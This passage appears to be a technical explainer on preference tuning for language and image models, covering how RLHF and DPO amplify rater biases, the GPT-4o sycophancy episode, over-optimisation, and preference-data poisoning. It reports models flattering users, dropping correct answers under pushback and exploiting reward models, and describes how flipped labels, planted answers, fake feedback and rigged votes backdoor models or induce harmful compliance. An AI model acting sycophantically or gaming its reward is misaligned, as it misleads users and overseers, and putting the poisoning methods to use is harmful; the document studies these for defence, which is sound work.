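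DanceGRPO, another method from 2025, adds randomness in much the same way, according to *Pave-GRPO* (2026). In tests reported in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025), DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both scored 0.67 on GenEval with FLUX.1-dev as the generator and CLIP as the reward. Fu and colleagues measured 0.66 for the original FLUX.1-dev. The generators and conditions differ too much for a strict comparison with Flow-GRPO's 95%, but the reward seems to matter more here than the choice between the two algorithms.

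More recent work has mainly made training faster. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that TempFlow-GRPO reached 97% on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600 steps to reach 95%. A method called AWM matched Flow-GRPO's results 8 to 24 times faster.

### Choosing between the two routes

The trade-off between Diffusion-DPO and reinforcement learning is much the same as the one between DPO and PPO for text. Diffusion-DPO needs less computing when a developer already has good preference pairs, while reinforcement learning works on the generator's current mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning and a version of DPO by a large margin, even when those methods also trained on newly generated images. However, Flow-GRPO needs more computing and depends more on the reward model.

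Reinforcement learning seems the better choice for tasks where a program can check the result, such as counting objects or writing signs. The case for it is weaker for beauty and style, because a generator that trains against PickScore for thousands of steps has many chances to exploit PickScore's mistakes.

### Preference tuning in released image models

Stable Diffusion 3 is a prominent released generator trained on preferences. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, its developers applied Diffusion-DPO to the large base models. They also used generators fine-tuned with DPO to train SD3-Turbo, a faster version that needs fewer denoising steps. The survey calls this tuning pivotal to Stable Diffusion 3's strong results, but the generator also had a new architecture, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores alone how much the preferences contributed.

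Diffusion-DPO works with any preference pairs, so a model fine-tuned with it wasn't necessarily trained on Pick-a-Pic. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, helped create Pick-a-Pic, but that isn't evidence that it trained Stable Diffusion 3 on the dataset.

Fu and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, show why a company might prefer its own data. They used Pick-a-Pic v2 for SD 1.5 and SDXL, which let them compare their method with earlier ones. For FLUX.1-dev, they built a private set of 186,000 pairs covering portraits, products, indoor scenes and other subjects, and had a vision-language model rewrite prompts that were too short or unclear. For Ovis-U1, an Alibaba model that generates and edits images, they assembled about 33,000 pairs that included edits. Pick-a-Pic has no examples of editing because its users could only ask for new images.

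## Biases in preference data and what optimisation does to them

Careful raters can still share a bias, such as choosing the longer of two similar answers. Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but makes a shared bias easier for a reward model to learn. When raters favour a feature that often accompanies quality, fine-tuning teaches the policy to produce that feature whether or not the output is good.

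### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose raters compare long and short answers that are otherwise equally good, and choose the long one 60% of the time. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss fits these choices best when the long answer scores higher by

log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Now suppose the starting model writes long answers half the time. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), so the odds of a long answer grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/β):

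| β | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split between long and short answers, and smaller values exaggerate it. OpenAI's value of 0.02 would in theory leave almost no short answers, even though raters chose the short answer 40% of the time in this example. The effect is weaker in practice because training stops well before the theoretical best policy and real answers differ in much besides length.

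Rejection sampling also amplifies a reward model's bias towards long answers. If half of all sampled answers are long and the answers are otherwise equal, the best-scoring of four is long unless all four are short, so about 94% of the selected answers are long. The size of the score difference doesn't matter here, because selection uses only the ranking.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. For any feature that an answer either has or lacks, the best policy changes its share by

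change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers with the feature, m₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over those answers, m₀ is the same average over the answers without the feature, and Z is the average over all answers. In the last row of the table, p is 0.5, m₁ is about 58 times m₀, and the change is 48 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never produces the feature. Fine-tuning therefore has little to amplify if the starting model almost always gives the same answer to a factual question, whatever the user believes.

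### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from PPO comes just from longer responses. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains pairs of replies from a language model that was told to write one better and one worse.

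| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained. The share was higher on Stack, at least partly because the starting model's answers there were already close to the length limit, so PPO couldn't gain much by extending them.

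The raters' preference for longer answers was weakest in the WebGPT data, yet the reward model trained on that data depended on length the most. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training to find out why. On most pairs, the reward models' predictions stayed close to 50/50. The models became confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Length is easy to detect, and a network that fails to learn why people chose one answer will rely on it. A developer therefore can't judge a reward model's bias from the bias in its data.

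They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the real reward models, with win rates of 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack, and 64% against 63% on RLCD. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won less often, at 48%, 57% and 52%. On WebGPT those longest answers averaged 141 tokens, while answers from the policy trained on length averaged only 118, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding such as repetition and pushed the policy towards fuller descriptions. But the judge was a group of 12 prompted OpenAI models, which may themselves favour long answers, so it's uncertain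 whether people would have agreed.

Three changes to the PPO stage helped only partly: a KL penalty three times as strong, a deduction for length, and leaving long answers out of training. Answers were shorter than with ordinary PPO but still longer than the starting model's, and rewards were lower. Deducting for length or leaving out long answers often prevented the reward from rising at all.

Changing the preference data had more varied results. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer was the shorter one as often as the longer one. On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared, the average answer fell to 148 tokens, and the judge preferred the new policy to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the reward model had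 apparently learned little except length. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

The remedy with the fewest side effects was to add pairs in which a rejected answer to the right prompt is ranked above a preferred answer to a different prompt. This halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, probably because it forces the network to use the prompt. A similar addition made PickScore less accurate, so the method doesn't necessarily work for images.

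These are small models from 2023, and the exact percentages won't hold for current ones. Comparing rewards within groups of similar length is still an easy test for any developer to run. It also avoids treating all length as padding, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs.

### Agreement with the user

A language model is sycophantic when it goes against the evidence to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. The assistants gave more praise to a poem, an argument or a maths solution when users said they had written or liked it. When users challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.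 Llama 2-Chat's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user said they really weren't sure.

The developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted

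P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each weight α gives the effect of one feature with the others held constant. This simple formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can amplify a preference of this size. In the earlier calculation with β = 0.1, a 56% preference leads the tuned model to give the preferred kind of answer 92% of the time.

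*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), challenges the idea that raters simply like agreement. A user who says something true should get agreement, so they had a language model check the user's claim before grading the answers. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test cases. They applied it to Anthropic's comparisons, to votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, the five-country dataset by Zhang and colleagues. The last column of the table leaves out pairs whose answers agreed with the user equally:

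| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Agreed more, without equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and they found it mostly where agreement was appropriate. Both points are fair, but a weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect after training, since 59% is close to the figure that rose to 98% above. They also point out that data full of correct claims can teach a reward model the broad rule that agreement earns a high score. The policy would then apply that rule to users who are wrong.

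The datasets differ most on wrong claims about moral or personal matters. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, they slightly favoured correction, by 2.3 points. Meta also made Community Alignment, and Smitha Milli worked on both studies, so an outside check would be useful. The answers in Community Alignment were also chosen to differ in values, so they may differ little in how far they agree with the user. Still, the result suggests that choosing different raters, prompts and candidate answers can keep much of the bias out of the data.

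Shapira and colleagues tested reward models directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. On about 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher score on average. When a reward model then picked the best of a growing number of answers, the picks became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on one question and more sycophantic on another. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

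An obvious remedy is to deduct points for endorsing a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that keeps a policy from becoming more sycophantic than its starting model:

deduction = β log(m₁ / m₀)

If every answer that agrees with the user scores 0.41 too high, 0.41 is subtracted from each of those scores. They haven't tried this version in training, although Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the scores used to select answers. The hard part is recognising when an answer endorses a false belief, because people often imply their beliefs rather than state them. If the detector is unreliable, a policy trained against it can learn to avoid detection while remaining sycophantic.

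Before the Claude 2 reward model scored an answer, Sharma and colleagues gave it a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. The answers it picked were then more truthful than those it picked without that conversation. Evidently the reward model could already distinguish some false answers from true ones but gave truth too little weight without the reminder.

Who writes the prompt may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic data, because they will prefer answers that confirm their own misconceptions. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, while Meta's annotators judged answers to their own. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but if it is right, having people judge outputs for their own prompts, which made Pick-a-Pic's choices informative, is risky for factual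 questions.

Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy, though Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for doing so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from an AI judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the instructions downplayed them. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

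Some sycophancy arises without further training. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A developer whose chatbot is sycophantic should therefore check what user information its prompt contains before attributing the sycophancy to the raters.

### Convincing mistakes and too much hedging

Raters can also reward a false answer because they miss the mistake. Suppose raters spot a subtle error in 30% of comparisons and otherwise choose whichever answer sounds more confident. A confident wrong answer then beats a cautious correct one 70% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Training also favours errors that are harder to spot, because those keep earning a high reward.

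Sharma and colleagues compared truthful corrections with well-written answers that confirmed a user's misconception. People and reward models usually preferred the correction, but sometimes preferred the answer that confirmed the misconception. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people wouldn't solve this, since they would miss the same errors. Sharma and colleagues recommend going beyond the unaided judgment of non-experts, for instance by helping raters check answers.

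Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's hedging came partly from their own instruction to reward epistemic humility. Hiring more contractors wouldn't have helped, because the new ones would have followed the same instruction. Ouyang and colleagues believe, but didn't test, that adversarial data collection could greatly reduce the hedging. Contractors would search for simple questions that make the model hedge, and their comparisons would train the reward model to favour direct answers where they are better.

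Telling raters to mark down overconfident answers protects against convincing mistakes but encourages hedging, and telling them to reward directness does the reverse. Raters need to reward confidence that the facts justify, which they can do only if they know the facts or can check them.

### Vivid, beautiful and explicit images

Pick-a-Pic has visual biases that work in the same way. One comes from the guidance scale, the setting that determines how strongly a diffusion model follows its prompt. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler combines the two:

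prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

With w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changes, which tends to give strong colours and contrast. Kirstain and colleagues varied w while collecting data, and users usually preferred images that an early version of Stable Diffusion XL made with w = 9 to those it made with w = 3.

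A preference for vivid images is reasonable, but if they keep winning, PickScore can learn to score images partly by how vivid they are. A generator trained on that score is then rewarded for making every image vivid, including a foggy morning or a faded photograph. The oversaturated colours that Fu and colleagues saw after long training with Diffusion-DPO may have the same cause, although that method also tends to make the preferred images worse.

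PickScore also favours attractive images. When Kirstain and colleagues examined cases where it disagreed with CLIP-H, they noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, even though that image sometimes followed the prompt less closely. A user who asks for three cats may well click on a beautiful picture of two over an ugly picture of three, and the click does not record that they would have liked a third cat. HPSv3++ addresses this by having annotators judge appearance and faithfulness separately. A developer can also add a program that counts the objects in the image.

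Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some explicit prompts and images remain in the Pick-a-Pic data despite their bans and filters. A list of forbidden phrases checks only the prompt, so it misses nude images generated from innocent prompts. If users preferred such images, a generator trained on their choices could learn to add nudity nobody requested. Anyone who uses the data should therefore run a classifier on the images.

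Preferences can also make a generator's images less varied, even when no single image looks wrong. Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often for the prompt "a doctor", and users choose the man 60% of the time. By the same calculation as for long answers, the best policy with β = 0.1 draws a man 98% of the time. No user asked for that imbalance, and a reward model that scores one image at a time can't detect it. In at least one well-documented case, Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train a generator on PickScore without a KL penalty, and its images for a given prompt became too alike. To notice such changes, a developer has to generate many images for the same prompt and compare them with the original generator's.

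### When a higher score means a worse output

Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where people also find the outputs better. Early results can be misleading, because mild optimisation may improve the outputs while stronger optimisation of the same reward may ruin them. Shapira and colleagues explain that this can happen because a few rare answers with extreme scores can outweigh all the others as optimisation gets stronger.

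Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the starting model's answers correct it while half endorse it. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives nearly all the endorsements 0, but an especially charming 1% of them get a 3. On average it strongly favours correction, yet the best policy behaves like this:

| Strength of the KL penalty | Answers that endorse the false belief | Average reward |
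|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.52 |
| β = 1 | 30% | 0.85 |
| β = 0.5 | 40% | 1.57 |
| β = 0.25 | 97% | 2.93 |

A developer who tracked only the reward would see steady improvement from the top of the table to the bottom. Testing the model at β = 1 would lead a developer to conclude that training makes it more honest.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against them. The smaller model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. The decline was less severe when the smaller models had more parameters or more training data. This set-up captures the errors a reward model makes in copying its raters, but not the raters'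 own biases. If raters like flattery, their approval can keep rising while the answers get worse.

Experiments with people and realistic tasks fit the pattern. Singhal and colleagues note that optimising too hard produced bizarre summaries in the 2020 summarisation study, and that in the 2023 AlpacaFarm study, human preference for the outputs fell once the reward passed a certain level. DeepSeek's decision to use preference rewards only for the last 400 steps of R1's training shows that the problem outlived these early models.

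### How far Meta's checks reached

Meta knew that its reward scores might stop matching human preferences, so it used several checks. In one, it also scored Llama 2-Chat with a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. If Llama 2-Chat had been exploiting quirks of the main reward models, the two sets of scores should have diverged, but Meta saw no divergence.

This is good evidence against errors specific to one network, but it can't rule out biases that both reward models share. The public data Meta lists includes Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, in which agreeing with the user helps an answer win, along with WebGPT and votes from StackExchange, where longer answers tend to win. If Meta's own annotators had the same preferences, both scores would have risen as Llama 2-Chat's answers became longer and more agreeable.

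Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 hadn't been trained on the preferences of Meta's annotators, so it could reveal whether Llama 2-Chat had merely adapted to them. It did give Llama 2-Chat a smaller lead over ChatGPT than Meta's own reward models had. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, so its judgment isn't free of common human biases. Sharma and colleagues found that it was sycophantic too, though it was the least easily swayed by a user's suggested answer.

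Fresh preference data was the best of the checks. Each week annotators compared answers from the newest models, so they could reject faulty answers that the old reward model had scored highly. Meta suspects that this is why it saw no divergence. But fresh data corrects only faults that annotators notice and dislike. Annotators who like agreement will keep preferring it in each new version. That may be part of why Llama 2-Chat could pass all these checks and still give up correct answers when users doubted them. Sharma and colleagues didn't compare it with the model before preference training, so their test can't establish how much of this behaviour came from the preferences.

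### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the same problem when it had much more experience and far more users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, in response. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

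The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI already combined many signals during reinforcement learning, including whether an answer was correct, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

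This account is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused. The update also made better use of users' saved memories, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode does fit the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, since everyone who rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was doing that.

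OpenAI's tests before the release failed for different reasons:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The same kind of reaction had just gone into the reward, so the test had little chance of exposing a bias in it. Meta's second reward model had the same weakness. The experts were the only check that didn't depend on what users liked in the moment, and OpenAI overruled them because the numbers looked good, which it later called the wrong decision.

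OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. It also said it would revise its training to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible goal but hard to measure, because the consequences of bad advice may appear months after a user has rated the response.

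The first post also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. Letting people ask for a blunter chatbot could reduce sycophancy, but giving the chatbot more information about its users could increase it, judging by what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with user profiles. Neither post says how much sycophancy would stop a release.

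## Deliberate manipulation of preference data

A shared bias can distort a model even when every rater is honest. People can also distort it deliberately, by making false choices or altering a dataset before developers train on it. Researchers call this preference poisoning. A company might do it to make a chatbot mention its products, or a political group to make it repeat a claim. This can work because a reward model or DPO learns from the recorded choice, whatever the reason for it.

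### Who could interfere, and where

The possible damage depends on which parts of a preference pair a person controls:

| Person | Writes the prompt | Writes the outputs | Makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contractor ranking answers | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Meta annotator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pick-a-Pic user | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot user pressing a feedback button | Yes | No | Yes |
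| Supplier of an open dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An OpenAI contractor who wanted InstructGPT to praise a product could only wait for an answer that praised it and rank that answer first. Someone who also writes the prompt can steer the model towards the output they want and then choose it. Someone who supplies a dataset can write everything in it, including the answers.

OpenAI had the smallest and most closely supervised group of contractors, which it had screened before hiring. But most comparisons had only one label, so there would usually have been no second label to check a false ranking against. The contractors also wrote the examples for supervised fine-tuning, so one person could influence two stages of training.

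Meta's content managers reviewed its annotators' work, but Meta also trained its reward models on public datasets, some of them built from StackExchange votes. For those datasets, it relied on whatever checks, if any, other people had made before it downloaded them.

Pick-a-Pic was the most open of the three, since anyone with a Gmail or Discord account could take part. The collection is over, so nobody can now alter the original data by clicking on images, and the remaining risk is that someone distributes a modified copy. Researchers still train on v2, but its original public download may no longer work, so they may have to trust a copy from someone else.

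### How much one person could change

The figures in this table are calculated from the projects' published totals, assuming that OpenAI's 40 or so contractors divided the work equally. Each would then have handled about 830 prompts, or 2.5% of the total. Pick-a-Pic's training set had 583,747 examples, and its accounts started with a limit of 1,000 interactions.

| Share of the training data | InstructGPT contractors needed | Pick-a-Pic accounts needed |
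|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about 2,900 Pick-a-Pic examples) | One, misranking a fifth of their prompts | 3 |
| 2% | One, misranking four fifths | 12 |
| 3% | Two, one of them only occasionally | 18 |
| 5% | Two | 30 |
| 10% | Four | 59 |

One person could easily create three accounts, but creating thirty would take some effort, and the team, which watched the activity logs, might have noticed. Kirstain and colleagues raised the limit over time, so an attacker would have needed fewer accounts later.

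A person can have more influence on PickScore than their share of the examples suggests, because its training gave each prompt about the same total weight, however many choices users had made for it. This limits the influence of someone who makes many choices for a single prompt, but favours someone who makes one choice for each of many prompts. A user who made 1,000 choices, each on a different prompt, would have supplied about 0.17% of the examples but about 2.6% of the weight.

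The same calculation isn't possible for Meta's annotators, because Meta didn't publish how many it used. Changing 0.5% of its 1,418,091 comparisons would have required about 7,100 false choices. If one public dataset made up a tenth of a training mix, its supplier could alter 0.5% of the mix by changing 5% of the dataset.

No one has tested what share of manipulated data would have been enough to change InstructGPT, Llama 2-Chat or PickScore. The shares in the table come from experiments on other models with other data, and the results vary too much for those shares to serve as thresholds.

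### What altered data did in experiments

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by the token. They flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on it, and used PPO to fine-tune a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The model gave a longer answer than a model trained on the original labels for 73.1% of prompts. With a less careful choice of labels to flip, the figure was 57.1%.

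This change would be hard to recognise as an attack. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, although the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. The answers also lengthened less than Singhal and colleagues saw on WebGPT, where nobody was trying to lengthen them.

Many other studies test backdoors, in which the model behaves normally except on requests with some feature that the attacker chose, so ordinary tests may not reveal that anything is wrong. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, used one to make models mention a particular company or political subject. They altered 3% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, including the text of the preferred answers, and trained 22 models with DPO. The table shows how much more often some of the models mentioned the chosen subject on the affected requests, averaged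 over four subjects:

| Model | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion parameters | 0.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 42.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 66.9 |
| Qwen 1.5, 14 billion | 81.9 |

The smaller Llama 2 was much more vulnerable than the larger one, but in the Qwen 2.5 family the 14-billion-parameter model was far more vulnerable than the smallest. The result also depended on the subject, as the smaller Llama 2 mentioned Tesla only 4.3 points more often but Donald Trump 95.9 points more often. The experiment required edited answers, which a rater choosing between answers could not have made, so it mainly applies to someone who supplies a dataset.

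In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether flipping preference labels could make models comply with harmful requests. With DPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, flipping 2% of the labels made the model comply with all the affected test requests, and flipping fewer had less effect. With PPO and a separate reward model, flipping 5% had no meaningful effect. They note that Pathmanathan and colleagues also found DPO easier to poison than PPO.

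The results changed when they also altered the supervised fine-tuning data. Under DPO, altering 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 23) and flipping at most 1% of the preference labels brought compliance close to 100%. Under PPO, altering 2% of the refusal examples and 5% of the preferences worked only in combination. With unaltered preferences, PPO and DPO had almost completely suppressed the effect of the altered refusals.

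A likely explanation is that a reward model can only reward answers the policy writes. If the policy always refuses a harmful request, a reward model that favours compliance has no compliant answers to reward. Altered supervised data makes the policy comply occasionally, and training with the reward model can then make compliance more frequent. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues succeeded with PPO alone, since every model sometimes writes a longer answer. Testing each stage separately could therefore give false reassurance in a project like InstructGPT, where the same people wrote examples and ranked answers.

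Image generators are vulnerable too. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) altered preference data to make generators add a chosen subject to images for certain prompts. They tested Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using Diffusion-DPO and Flow-GRPO, and report success rates of up to 96.88%, though typical rates may be lower.

In one version, the attacker supplies only images and prompts, and honest raters make the choices. The preferred images look normal to people but mislead the network that learns from them. This attack wouldn't have worked through the Pick-a-Pic application, because its users couldn't upload images, but someone who distributes an altered dataset could use it. It also assumes that the attacker knows which public network the reward model started from. PickScore started from CLIP-H, as stated in its paper. Duan and colleagues acknowledge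 that their study assumes, without verifying, that the attacker has access to a company's annotation process.

The number of possible targets has grown. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 generators, including five that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan released between August and December 2025. The makers of all five say they used preference training. Models that answer questions about images are another target. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success rates for attacks on two such Qwen3 models after altering 2% of the preference pairs for a persuasion task.

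### Feedback buttons and public votes

A chatbot's feedback buttons let millions of people contribute preferences without screening. The GPT-4o episode confirmed that a company may train on this feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who approves false statements the model has produced. They added 200 such examples to 1,800 ordinary ones and used the mixture to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with KTO. This method learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between paired responses.

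The false statements were about an invented animal. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the simulated user had worded the requests. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

However, people seldom give a chatbot two answers to choose from, and the effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, of which up to 40% were false, it still gave its original answers about the animal. With 10,000 examples, half of them false, 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure computer code was the exception, as 60% of the model's solutions contained the security flaw after training on only 200 altered examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does sometimes than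 to teach it a new fact.

They also say the attack has comparable effects under DPO, but their figures don't support this well. The false choice appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The tests also used small open models, and companies may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't see.

Public comparison sites have a similar weakness. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks the models from their votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations that false votes could raise a chosen model's position. Votes in comparisons that don't include the chosen model can also help it, because each model's position depends partly on votes about the others. An operator who only looks for suspicious votes in favour of one model would therefore miss some of the false votes. These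 votes can mislead customers who consult the ranking and can enter training data, since researchers reuse the site's votes as preference pairs.

### Evidence that manipulation is harder than it looks

A model can learn a planted preference without acting on it much. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, altered 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset so that the preferred answers on a certain subject expressed a negative opinion. After training, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in almost all the altered pairs, but far fewer of their own answers to new prompts expressed the opinion:

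| Model | Altered pairs with the preference learned | New answers with the opinion, before | New answers with the opinion, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is DPO's reliance on the difference between two answers, which can grow without the preferred answer becoming more likely. An increase to 30% could still matter in a product, but 7% after altering a tenth of the data is a poor result for an attacker. Since a learned preference may not show up in a model's answers, studies should measure what the model writes. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that reward models trained on planted answers strongly preferred them even to the answers that people had originally chosen. This shows that the reward models changed, but not how much a policy trained with them would change.

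Theory also gives some reason for optimism. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that the number of false pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. An attacker who needs 1,000 pairs to mislead training on 100,000 would then need about 10,000 for a million. Like Nika and colleagues, Yang and colleagues study a simplified kind of policy, called log-linear, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and training only adjusts their weights. They show that flipping one label then changes the gradient of the DPO loss by a fixed amount, no larger than 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

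number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where g is the gradient of the loss on the unaltered data, calculated at the policy the attacker wants. Its length measures how strongly the honest data pulls away from that policy. If β is 0.1 and the length is 200, the attacker must flip at least 1,000 labels. The loss is a sum over all pairs, so doubling the amount of similar honest data would roughly double the length, and with it the minimum number of flips.

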